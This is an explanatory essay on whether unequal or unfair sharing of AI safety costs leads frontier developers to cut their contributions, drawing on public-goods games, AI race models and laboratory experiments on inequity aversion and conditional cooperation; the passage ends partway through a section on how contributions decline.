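# Whether unfair sharing of safety costs reduces what AI developers contribute

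## Shared safety work as a public good

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), do much of this work on their own products at their own expense. They can also do some of it together or for one another, for example by testing models jointly, paying into a research fund, writing common standards, reporting incidents, or agreeing to hold back a release. The costs of this shared work are rarely split evenly, and a developer whose managers think its share is too large may contribute less or withdraw. Economists have long studied the same difficulty in other groups as the problem of public goods, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

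Developers mostly decide for themselves how much to contribute to shared safety work. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. They noted that most risk management of this kind was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

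### What developers can share, and what it costs them

A contribution here means anything a developer gives to shared safety work: money, computing power, staff, access to its models, disclosure, or delay. A research fund takes money, which is easy to count. A joint test takes computing power, engineers' time, and access, since outsiders probe a model that the company might prefer to keep to itself. Drafting a standard takes little beyond staff time. Complying with it takes more when a developer has to change its practices, but a company whose existing practice became the standard may have to change almost nothing.

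An incident report takes little work to write, but it may embarrass the company, help someone who wants to sue it, or reveal how a system works. A company that delays a release loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival that released first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes giving up resources for a pooled effort, as volunteers for military service do, from constraining one's own conduct, as a firm does when it limits pollution. An agreed delay in releasing a product is a constraint, and the resulting loss is hard to account for because no payment records it. Two developers can agree on how much each paid into a fund and still disagree about which of them lost more by waiting.

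Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may help people both oversee a system and build a stronger one, so a developer that publishes its interpretability results may be giving rivals a commercial improvement. Testing protocols, monitoring tools and procedures for handling incidents are easier to separate from capability improvements.

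### How far the benefits are public

A public good benefits all members of a group, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists usually require it to have two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out. It must be non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is impractical to keep others from using it. Street lighting has both properties, unlike a grain of rice, which has neither.

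Published safety research is close to a pure public good, because any developer can use a published technique without leaving less for others. But the computing power, funding and skilled staff that the research requires are rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues observe, so a developer pays for something that everyone can then use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research has high fixed costs, which someone must pay before knowing whether the work will succeed. Both are reasons to expect companies to do too little safety research.

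Testing one's own model is closer to a private good, because the developer finds faults before its customers do and keeps most of the gain. Some of the benefit still spills over to people who never bought the product but might have been harmed by it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) makes this argument about training data that reduces harmful output. Such data is expensive to collect, and each developer has a reason to let another collect it. The paper also suggests that developers who spend more time on it are "plausibly less competitive". It leaves that question open and calls for more study, because the answer depends on whether customers abandon unsafe products.

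The operators of a shared test facility can turn away developers who don't pay, which gives developers a reason to contribute that they don't have with published research. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that non-payers can be kept from using. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* calls it an excludable public good. A facility with a long queue is also rival, because one developer's use delays another's.

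An industry body can publish standards and incident reports or share them only with its members, and how public they are depends more on that choice than on their content. The benefits of an agreed delay can't be limited to the developers that take part. If several developers wait while researchers fix a serious flaw, the risk falls for everyone, including a developer that released on schedule and took customers from the companies that waited.

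The outcome of shared safety work also depends on how separate efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns from the literature on global public goods. In the first, the outcome depends on the total contributed. Incident reporting looks like this, since each extra report adds to what everyone knows. In the second, the outcome depends on the least careful participant. This is the worry with delay, since three companies that wait achieve little if a fourth releases an equally dangerous system. In the third, one success is enough for everyone, as when a single laboratory finds a method that makes models more robust. A developer's fair share is easiest to discuss in the first pattern. In the third, most of the cost may fall on the laboratory that succeeds, however the others behave.

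### The contribution game

The standard model of the problem is a small game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran it with groups of four people, and the numbers work just as well for four imaginary developers. Each developer holds 20 units, which can stand for money, computing time or anything else it might give. All four decide at once how many units to keep and how many to put into shared safety work. Every unit that one of them contributes returns 0.4 units to each of the four, the giver included. That 0.4 is the marginal return: what one member gets back from each unit it contributes. So each developer ends with

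payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

*Conducting interactive experiments online* describes the same game differently. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the four players, so each player again receives 0.4 for every unit contributed.

Suppose that each developer gives either everything or nothing.

| Developers that contribute all 20 units | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
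|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

If all four developers contribute everything, they end with 32 units each, against 20 each if nobody contributes. Yet whatever the others do, each developer ends with more by free riding, which means benefiting from a public good without contributing to it. If the other three contribute everything, a developer ends with 32 units if it does the same and 44 if it contributes nothing. If the others contribute nothing, it ends with 8 units if it contributes everything and 20 if it keeps everything. The difference is always 12 units because a developer gets back only 0.4 for each of the 20 units it contributes, a loss of 0.6 per unit. The group as a whole gets 1.6 from each unit contributed.

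With one free rider, the other three each end with 24, which is still more than the 20 they would have had if no one had contributed. In the row with two contributors, each of those two ends with 16, which is less than 20.

Real players are less calculating than those in the model. Groups in such experiments typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of what would be best for them jointly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on public goods, and the amount falls as they repeat the game. Fehr and Gächter's groups played ten rounds, and when players could not punish each other, between 53 and 75 percent gave nothing in the last round. These were people in a laboratory playing for modest sums, and the 0.4 is the experimenters' choice, not an estimate of what safety work returns to any company. The results do show that people often give even when it is against their self-interest,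 and a sense of unfairness could reduce their willingness to do so.

With four members, the game is a dilemma only if the marginal return is above 0.25 and below 1. Below 0.25, the group as a whole loses by contributing. At exactly 1, a developer gets back every unit it contributes, and above 1 it does best by contributing everything, even if the others contribute nothing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, built privileged groups of three, with a return of 1.5 for one player and 0.5 for the others.

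Something similar could hold for a large AI developer with more to lose than its rivals from an accident that frightens customers away from the whole industry. Suppose one of the four developers has a return of 1.2 and is the only one to contribute. It ends with 24 units, which is more than the 20 it would have had otherwise but less than the 28 that each of the other three ends with. That developer no longer faces a dilemma, since contributing is in its interest, but the other three still do.

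A threshold public good changes the incentives in another way, because it provides nothing until total contributions reach a set level. A test facility, for example, is either built or not. Suppose it costs 40 units and is worth 16 to each of the four developers. Its total value is 64, so it is worth building, and an equal share of the cost is 10. If three developers have paid their shares, the fourth gains by paying, because its 10 units secure a benefit worth 16. If no one else has paid, its 10 units buy nothing. Everyone paying and no one paying are therefore both stable outcomes.

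Free riding then matters less than how the cost is split. Each developer would be glad to pay 6 while someone else pays 14, and each can hold out for that, but the facility may then never get built. Experiments give some reason to take this risk seriously. In studies reviewed in the encyclopedia's entry on public goods, contributions were larger when the threshold was higher, but groups were less likely to reach it.

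According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, free rider problems tend to arise where one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. That assumption holds for a taxpayer among millions, but it fits frontier AI developers badly. They are few and watch each other closely, so if one pulls out of a joint programme, the rest will probably notice and may follow. This can help cooperation, because a developer that expects others to copy its withdrawal has a reason to stay. It also means that one company's grievance can do a good deal of damage to cooperation.

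### Unequal, unfair and perceived as unfair

People who argue about shared costs often confuse three things. The first is an unequal burden, which is a measurable difference in what members pay or lose. Suppose a joint testing team asks every developer for ten engineers. A company with a thousand employees gives up 1 percent of its staff, while one with fifty gives up 20 percent. The burden is equal by headcount but very unequal as a share of staff. Whether a burden is unequal is a factual question, but people have to choose a measure before they can answer it by counting.

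Whether the burden is unfair also depends on a moral standard. One could hold that the larger company should send more engineers because it can spare them, that the company with the riskiest models should send more, or that ten each is fair because everyone gets the same test results. Cost-sharing rules, the formulas that set each member's share, reflect different standards. Knowing how equal the burdens are is therefore not enough to tell whether they are fair.

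Perceived unfairness is a member's judgement that its burden is larger than it should be, either compared with others' burdens or because of how it was set. This judgement, rather than actual unfairness, is what could affect behaviour, and it may be mistaken. A company's managers know their own computing bill exactly but know their rivals' contributions largely from what those rivals choose to announce, so they may believe they carry more than their share when they don't. They may also carry too much and never find out. People within a company may disagree as well, with safety staff thinking a share reasonable and investors thinking it outrageous.

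Differences between members make such judgements harder. Reuben and Riedl note that when one member gains more than the rest from the public good, the others may see its large contribution as self-interest and feel no duty to match it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that if governments treat AI safety as a public good, they may expect companies to share their advances while still bearing the cost of development, and companies might then invest less. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what any company did.

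A developer with a grievance can give less, leave, or refuse to join in the first place. Outsiders will notice if it leaves, but they may never notice if it stays and gives less, perhaps by sending junior engineers or offering an older model for testing. If it never joins, there is no earlier contribution from which to measure the fall. The loss from leaving depends on the good. A developer that quits a members-only test facility loses access to it, while one that stops funding published research can still read it. If enough developers refuse at the outset, the work never begins, and there is nothing for anyone to free-ride on.

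None of these responses shows by itself that unfairness was the cause. A developer with high safety costs has a financial reason to cut back, and a competitive one too if its rivals pay less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats free riding on others' safety investments separately from race dynamics, in which competitive pressure undermines safety directly. Either could lead a developer to leave an agreement that its managers consider fair. Cost, competitive loss and resentment are hard to separate because they usually occur together, and the company that pays the most is also likely to lose the most ground to rivals and complain the most.

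There is nonetheless some reason to expect perceived unfairness to lower contributions beyond what cost and competition already explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "sucker effect", a reluctance to contribute that comes from not wanting others to take advantage of one's efforts, and that can operate even where contributing would be worth the direct cost. If a developer with a marginal return above 1 cut its contribution out of resentment, it would lose more than it saved, so saving money could not explain the cut. A more general test would compare developers that face the same bill, return and competitive loss, and differ only in whether their managers think the share is fair.

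## How unequal costs reduce safety effort through competition alone

Competition can lead a developer to cut back its safety work even if no one in the company feels wronged. Safety work uses money and computing power that could have gone into building better models, so a developer that spends more on it than its rivals may fall behind, and may then spend less to keep up. Almost all the evidence for this explanation comes from mathematical models of what self-interested developers would do under stated assumptions, rather than from observing what companies have done.

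### A race for one prize

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a budget of 10 and compete for a prize worth 100, such as the leading position in a new market. Each developer spends whatever it doesn't spend on safety on capability, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spent on capability.

| Safety spending, A and B | Left for capability, A and B | Chance of winning, A and B | Total safety spending |
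|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6 and 9 | 40% and 60% | 5 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 50% and 50% | 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 9 and 9 | 50% and 50% | 2 |

Total safety spending is 5 in both of the first two rows, but the uneven split lowers A's expected prize from 50 to 40 and raises B's from 50 to 60. This shift depends only on the difference in their spending, so two developers that each spent 5 on safety would still have equal chances. If A matches B by cutting its spending from 4 to 1, its expected prize returns to 50, and total safety spending falls from 5 to 2.

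The pressure is also greater on the developer that already pays more. Starting from the first row, A would lose about 4.3 percentage points by adding one more unit of safety, while B would lose only about 2.9.

A has a reason not to make the cut if a disaster would destroy the prize for both of them, but that reason may be weak. Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster is 90 percent when A spends 4. A's expected prize is then 36, and the cut would increase it as long as the chance of avoiding a disaster stayed above 72 percent. So A could gain from a cut that raised the risk of disaster from 10 percent to 27 percent.

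*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that compete for customers with products built on another company's language model. A firm's profit falls when its own costs rise and grows when its rivals' costs rise, especially if their products are close substitutes. Suppose two firms each have costs of 0.2 per unit, on a scale where 1 is the most a customer would pay, and one firm's costs rise to 0.3. By Tsoy's formula, that firm's profit falls by 31 percent if the products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and by 40 percent if they are very similar (0.9). The rival's profit grows by about 9 percent if the products are moderately similar and by more than 20 percent if they are very similar.

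Tsoy's main result is nevertheless that competition generally leads the firms that build the products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Safer products cause fewer costly accidents, and a firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals. The company that supplies the underlying AI model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's economic model covers everyday failures such as unqualified advice, not catastrophes. It suggests that competition is a greater threat to shared safety work, where one developer pays and all of them benefit, than to work that improves a developer's own product.

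### How much trust cooperation needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, set out the conditions under which companies would resist this pressure. In their model, two companies each decide whether to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which counts as cooperating, or to let it drop. A company receives a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it lets its investment drop while the other cooperates, and d if neither cooperates. If it puts the chance that the other will cooperate at p, it should cooperate when

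p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues conclude from this that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more when all cooperate, lose less if they cooperate alone, gain less by exploiting each other's restraint, and suffer more if nobody cooperates.

An unequal cost lowers both a and b, because a company bears it whenever it cooperates. Suppose cooperating earns a company 10 if the other company also cooperates (a) and 2 if it doesn't (b), while not cooperating earns it 8 and 4 in the same two cases. The company then cooperates if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If cooperating costs it one unit more, a and b fall to 9 and 1, and it needs to think cooperation is more than 75 percent likely. If cooperating costs it two units more, it gains nothing by cooperating, even if it is certain the other will.

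The effect can spread to the company with the lower cost. If its managers know that their rival needs 75 percent confidence to cooperate, they have reason to expect less cooperation and may withdraw first. Askell and colleagues describe vicious cycles in which one company's loss of trust justifies the other's. They also consider a case in which cooperation would benefit the two companies overall but leave one worse off than if neither cooperated. Cooperation is then more likely if the companies can bargain over how to divide the gain.

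The model leaves out that companies can cooperate partially and may let safety slip without deciding to. It also leaves out that they interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. The analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever moves first, and Askell and colleagues offer it as a study of pessimistic cases rather than a forecast. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms either to release a system too early to gain the first-mover advantage, or to wait and learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

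### High costs and large groups

A high cost can reduce contributions even if group members aren't competing for anything. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) simulated how adherence to ethics guidelines might spread among 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20. Each researcher has an endowment of 1 and either follows a norm, at a cost of c, or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, there is a probability r that every member loses a fraction m of the endowment, an expected loss of r × m. Otherwise, there is no further loss. Researchers tend to copy others who did better.

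Cooperation did best when the cost was low, the expected loss was high and groups were small. Group size matters because this is a threshold public good, so a contribution helps only if it brings the group up to the required number. On average, contributing pays only if

chance of being the deciding contributor > c ÷ (r × m).

With a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.5, a member benefits from contributing only if the chance that their contribution decides whether the group succeeds is above 20 percent. If half the members must contribute and each does so independently with the same probability, that chance can reach 44 percent in a group of four. In a group of twenty it never gets above about 18 percent, so each member does better by not contributing.

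LaCroix and Mohseni gave every researcher the same cost, but the condition also applies to a single member with a higher cost. At a cost of 0.3, that member would need a 60 percent chance of being decisive, which is higher than the chance even in the group of four. That member would stop contributing, and the other three would have to make the two necessary contributions. There are few frontier developers, which should help, and unlike the simulated researchers, they aren't grouped at random. They can talk to one another and often know whether an effort would fail without them.

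### Why helping the cautious developer can backfire

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which a disaster would harm every developer. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, much as in the example of A and B. Safety increases with the computing power devoted to it and, in the usual case, becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. After a disaster, nobody receives the prize and every developer bears a loss.

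Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find equilibria, sets of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. They tested their claims under many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general. If all developers pay the same price for computing power, raising that price makes a disaster less likely only when a given percentage increase in performance harms safety more than the same percentage increase in safety spending improves it.

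Subsidising one developer deliberately creates a difference in costs. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The benefit of a large subsidy depends on the prize being fixed. If the prize were larger for a better system, even a dominant developer would have some reason to hurry.

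Jensen and colleagues compared the effects of subsidizing each of two developers that differ only in how much they expect to lose in a disaster. Under many of the assumptions they tried, overall safety was higher when the less cautious developer got the subsidy. That developer then feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its cautious rival gives up relatively little safety to compete. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy instead, the other cuts its safety spending to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up the difference.

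They also defined caution another way, as the belief that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising the developer with that belief was reliably better than subsidising its rival only if their beliefs differed greatly and only the winner could cause a disaster. If the cautious developer was only somewhat more cautious, subsidising it often reduced safety.

If a shared programme charges one developer more than its rival, that developer's relative costs rise and it becomes less competitive. But the effect on total safety depends on how the rival responds, and a rival with a comfortable lead may become more careful.

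### Identical developers also race

Developers can neglect safety even if their costs are equal. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical developers that choose how much computing power to put into capability research, knowing that a disaster at any of them would ruin all three. In the model, when a rule binds all three developers, one more month of delay is worth accepting if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.0025. For a developer that sets its own pace while the others race, the reduction must be about 0.083, or 33 times as large.

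Most of the difference, 0.075, arises because speed improves a developer's odds of winning. Another 0.005 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. If speed no longer affected the odds of winning, the chance would be 12 percent even without a common rule. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at the assumed speed, so the importance of competition is partly built into the model. Its importance also depends on the order of the calculation. Competition explains about 91 percent of the gap in risk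 if Gan removes it before he removes the neglect of shared hazard, and 39 percent if he removes it afterwards.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

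A developer with high safety costs might therefore have made some of the same safety cuts even if its costs had equaled its rivals'. These models provide little evidence of how much unequal costs add to the cuts. The developers in Gan's model are identical, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) leaves differences in how much each developer would lose in a catastrophe to future work.

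### When a large developer pays anyway

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson calls a group "privileged" if one member gains by contributing even when the others give nothing. For example, suppose a safety programme costs 10 and is worth 60 in total to an industry of seven companies. A company that receives a quarter of the benefit receives 15, so it would rather pay the whole bill than go without. The other six receive an eighth each, or 7.5, so none of them would pay for it alone.

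Olson concluded that large members tend to carry a disproportionate share of the burden, which he called an "exploitation" of the great by the small. He also expected the group to end up with too little of the good, because the large member stops contributing when another unit costs it more than it gains, however much the others would benefit. Economists have since tested the argument on military spending in NATO.

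This reasoning implies that an unequal burden need not drive the largest contributor away, but it assumes that the member's stake is fixed. In a race, a developer's stake shrinks when it spends on safety. When A spent 4 on safety and B spent 1, A's expected prize fell from 50 to 40, so A had less to lose in a disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when a leading firm would still hold back. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm that pauses while its rival continues loses profit.

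In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the leader's capability, so the follower's racing adds no risk until it catches up. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. This equilibrium exists when the danger is high enough, but both firms race when the danger is low. The leader carries the burden of restraint alone, as Olson's argument would suggest, but only while it is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities from each other.

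Large contributors are less dependable when the race is close. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder because each has more to gain by exploiting the other's restraint. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly finds that when rival states are highly adversarial, a laggard that is not far behind is willing to cut corners for a chance of an advantage.

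### Telling competitive loss from unfairness

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate competition from resentment. Pairs of players raced over at least five rounds. Choosing Safe moved a player forward by 1 step. Choosing Unsafe moved a player forward by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum setback risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference.

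Across 2,888 decisions, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round, which raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90 percent. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another.

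A player who responds to a rival's unsafe move with an unsafe move may be defending their position or retaliating, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. The players also had no shared burden that could be divided unfairly, because each bore only their own risk.

A clearer test needs a contribution that doesn't affect the developer's competitive position. Equal positions aren't enough. Suppose B loses 3 units of its budget in a fire, so both developers have 6 left for capability, while A still spends 4 on safety and B spends 1. Their chances are now equal, but competition still gives A a reason to cut safety spending, because moving one unit to capability would raise its chances by almost 4 percentage points.

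Contributions that neither developer could have spent on capability, such as money that a donor has restricted to safety work, would be more informative. Suppose A's managers accept a bill when B pays the same amount but object to that bill when B pays less. Their own cost hasn't changed, and they can't be worried about falling behind B, because B can't spend the money it saves on capability. Perceived unfairness is then the more likely explanation.

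Researchers could also keep the payments fixed and vary how the developers arrived at them. With safety spending of 4 and 1, A's chance of winning is 40 percent whether both companies agreed on the formula or B imposed it. If A contributes less when B imposed the formula, competition in this race doesn't explain the difference.

What a developer cuts may also help distinguish competition from resentment. A developer that fears for its position should first cut the measures that slow it down most, such as release delays and computing power used for safety work, and keep easy commitments like attending meetings on standards. If it abandons those too, resentment becomes more plausible. The reaction of the developer with the lighter burden is also informative, because that developer has gained ground and has no competitive reason to complain. An offer to take on more of the burden could reflect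 inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some benefit to avoid ending up with less, or more, than others, although its managers might just be afraid that their partner will leave.

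## How a sense of unfairness lowers contributions

Resentment can reduce shared safety work even when no developer fears losing customers. A developer's managers may compare their company's contribution with those of other companies, judge the difference unfair, and cut back. Developers that had been matching that contribution may then cut back too. Economists have studied each of these steps, but mostly in laboratory games with students playing for small sums, so the evidence is about individuals rather than companies.

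### Disliking an unequal outcome

People care about both the size of their payoff and how it compares with other people's. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had subjects rank outcomes that divided money differently between themselves and another person. Whatever they earned themselves, subjects much preferred the other person to earn the same amount rather than more. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, but less strongly.

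Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, cite this result in support of their formula for inequity aversion. In a group of n players, the utility, or overall satisfaction, of player i is

U_i = x_i − α_i × [1 ÷ (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i × [1 ÷ (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is player i's own payoff, and each sum runs over all the other players, j. The second term is the total amount by which better-off players are ahead of player i, divided by the number of other players and multiplied by α_i, which measures how much player i dislikes being behind. The third term is the same calculation for worse-off players, with β_i measuring how much player i dislikes being ahead. A purely selfish player has an α and a β of zero, which leaves only x_i.

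Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and never larger than α. In a two-player game, a player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. A player with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

The formula compares players' final payoffs, so two developers who pay the same amount into a test facility could still end up unequal if one gains more from it. The formula also rests on an assumption about whom players compare themselves with. Laboratory subjects arrive as equals and know nothing about each other, so Fehr and Schmidt think it natural to assume that they compare themselves with the rest of their group and regard equal payoffs as fair. They leave the question open for other settings. A small developer's managers might reach opposite conclusions about whether their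 burden is fair, depending on whether they compare it with that of another small company or that of the market leader.

### One selfish developer among four

Fehr and Schmidt applied the formula to the contribution game, where the marginal return is *a*. Contributing a unit costs a player 1 − *a* in money. It also reduces any lead the player has over the others, and that reduction is worth at most β to the player. If *a* + β is below 1, the player will contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

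Let k be the number of such players. Fehr and Schmidt prove that nobody contributes in equilibrium if

k ÷ (n − 1) > a ÷ 2.

Contributions can survive if, for every one of the remaining players,

k ÷ (n − 1) < (a + β − 1) ÷ (α + β).

Suppose one of four developers is selfish, so k ÷ (n − 1) is one third, or 0.333. At a marginal return of 0.4, a ÷ 2 is 0.2, which is less than 0.333, so no one contributes. At a return of 0.8, a ÷ 2 is 0.4, so the first condition no longer rules out contributions. If the other three developers each have an α and a β of 0.8, the right-hand side of the second condition is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 0.375. That is just above 0.333, so the three can keep contributing while the fourth gives nothing.

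The payoffs in the table show why. Each developer has 20 units, and the payoffs are for one of the three fair-minded developers when the other two contribute all of theirs.

| Marginal return | Payoff if it contributes | Utility if it contributes | Payoff if it stops | Utility if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24 | 18.7 | 36 | 25.3 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 42.7 | 52 | 41.3 |

At a return of 0.8, stopping would earn the developer 4 more units but leave it 20 units ahead of two partners that are still contributing, and it dislikes that enough to keep contributing. At a return of 0.4, stopping would earn it 12 more units, and it would stop under any permitted values of α and β. The developer loses 0.6 of a unit of money for each unit it contributes. Each unit also brings it one unit closer to each of its two partners but puts it one unit further behind the free rider, and the net value of those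 two changes is always less than a third of a unit.

If α is 1.2 instead of 0.8, the three developers resent the free rider more. With the bill unchanged and the return still at 0.8, contributing gives each of them a utility of 40 and stopping still gives 41.3, so each is better off stopping. In this model, a stronger dislike of being behind is enough to end the contributions.

Cooperation is fragile even at 0.8. If one of the three contributors leaves for any reason, each of the other two has a utility of 21.3 if it continues and 30.7 if it stops, so both stop. All four then end with 20 units. That outcome is also an equilibrium from the start, because a developer that expects nobody else to contribute has no reason to contribute.

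It is less clear how well the model's predictions match behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt gathered results from earlier experiments with 1,042 subjects, nearly all with marginal returns of 0.5 or less, and found that 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the last round. In one of those experiments, 83 percent gave nothing when the return was 0.3, compared with 57 percent when it was 0.75. But purely selfish players would also give nothing in the last round, so the high rate of free riding doesn't show that players felt exploited. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, found that people who made a single decision did not contribute significantly more when the return was higher. Making a shared programme more valuable to its members might therefore offset resentment less than the example suggests.

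### Outcomes, intentions and procedures

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on what each player ends up with. The economist Matthew Rabin had proposed in 1993 that people also care about intentions, and want to be kind to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter but left them out of the formula, partly because Rabin's model covers only two-person games.

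Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used a version of the ultimatum game to test whether a proposer's intentions affect how people respond to an offer. One player proposes how to divide 10 points, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer could always keep 8 points and offer 2, but the alternative varied. When the proposer could have offered an even split, 44 percent of responders rejected the offer of 2, compared with 18 percent when the proposer had no alternative and 9 percent when the alternative was to keep all 10 points.

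Accepting would have given the responder 2 points in every case, so the differences in rejection rates must come from what the proposer's choice revealed about the proposer. The 18 percent who rejected an offer the proposer couldn't have improved seem to have objected to the inequality itself.

The way a rule is chosen can affect how much people cooperate, even if nobody meant any harm. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Subjects then voted on whether to change the payoffs so that a player would no longer gain by defecting against a cooperator. For each group, a computer randomly either followed the vote or made the choice itself. Subjects cooperated more under the new payoffs when their group had voted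 for them than when the computer had imposed them.

Groups that vote for such a change may be more cooperative to begin with. The random step let the experimenters account for this by comparing people who had voted the same way. But members also learn from a successful vote that most of their group wants to cooperate, and some may have cooperated for that reason rather than because they thought the procedure fair. The computer's choice was also arbitrary rather than biased, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a rival writes the rules.

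These distinctions affect how a group could resolve a complaint. Suppose a developer pays twice as much as its rival for joint testing. If its managers dislike the difference itself, only a change in the payments or a compensating benefit will satisfy them. If they think the rival is hiding computing power it could have contributed, an audit might help. If they object that the rival drafted the formula, a vote on the same formula might be enough.

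### How one cut leads to others

A developer that cuts its contribution may also lead others to cut theirs. This depends on conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more and less when they contribute less. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured it directly with 44 students in Zurich, who played the four-player contribution game once, with a marginal return of 0.4.

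Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. The student then filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one student in each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three contributed what they had first chosen. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student real money, and because there was only one round, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

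Half the students, the conditional cooperators, entered larger contributions when the others gave more. Only four of these 22 students matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others, and fewer than 12 percent of all 22 students' entries were above the others' average. Thirteen students entered zero throughout. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 units and then gave less as the others gave more.

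Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and found similar proportions.

| Type | Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 students | Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 students |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 55% |
| Free riders | 30% | 23% |
| Give more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

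The same 140 students also played ten rounds of the ordinary game in groups that changed every round. Before learning each round's result, they guessed what the others would contribute and earned a little extra for an accurate guess. Average contributions started at about 8 units and fell in all six sessions.

Fischbacher and Gächter wanted to know whether contributions fell because players became more pessimistic or because they matched others only in part. They found that a player's expectation in each round was roughly

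0.57 × the player's previous expectation + 0.42 × what the others gave in the previous round + 0.12.

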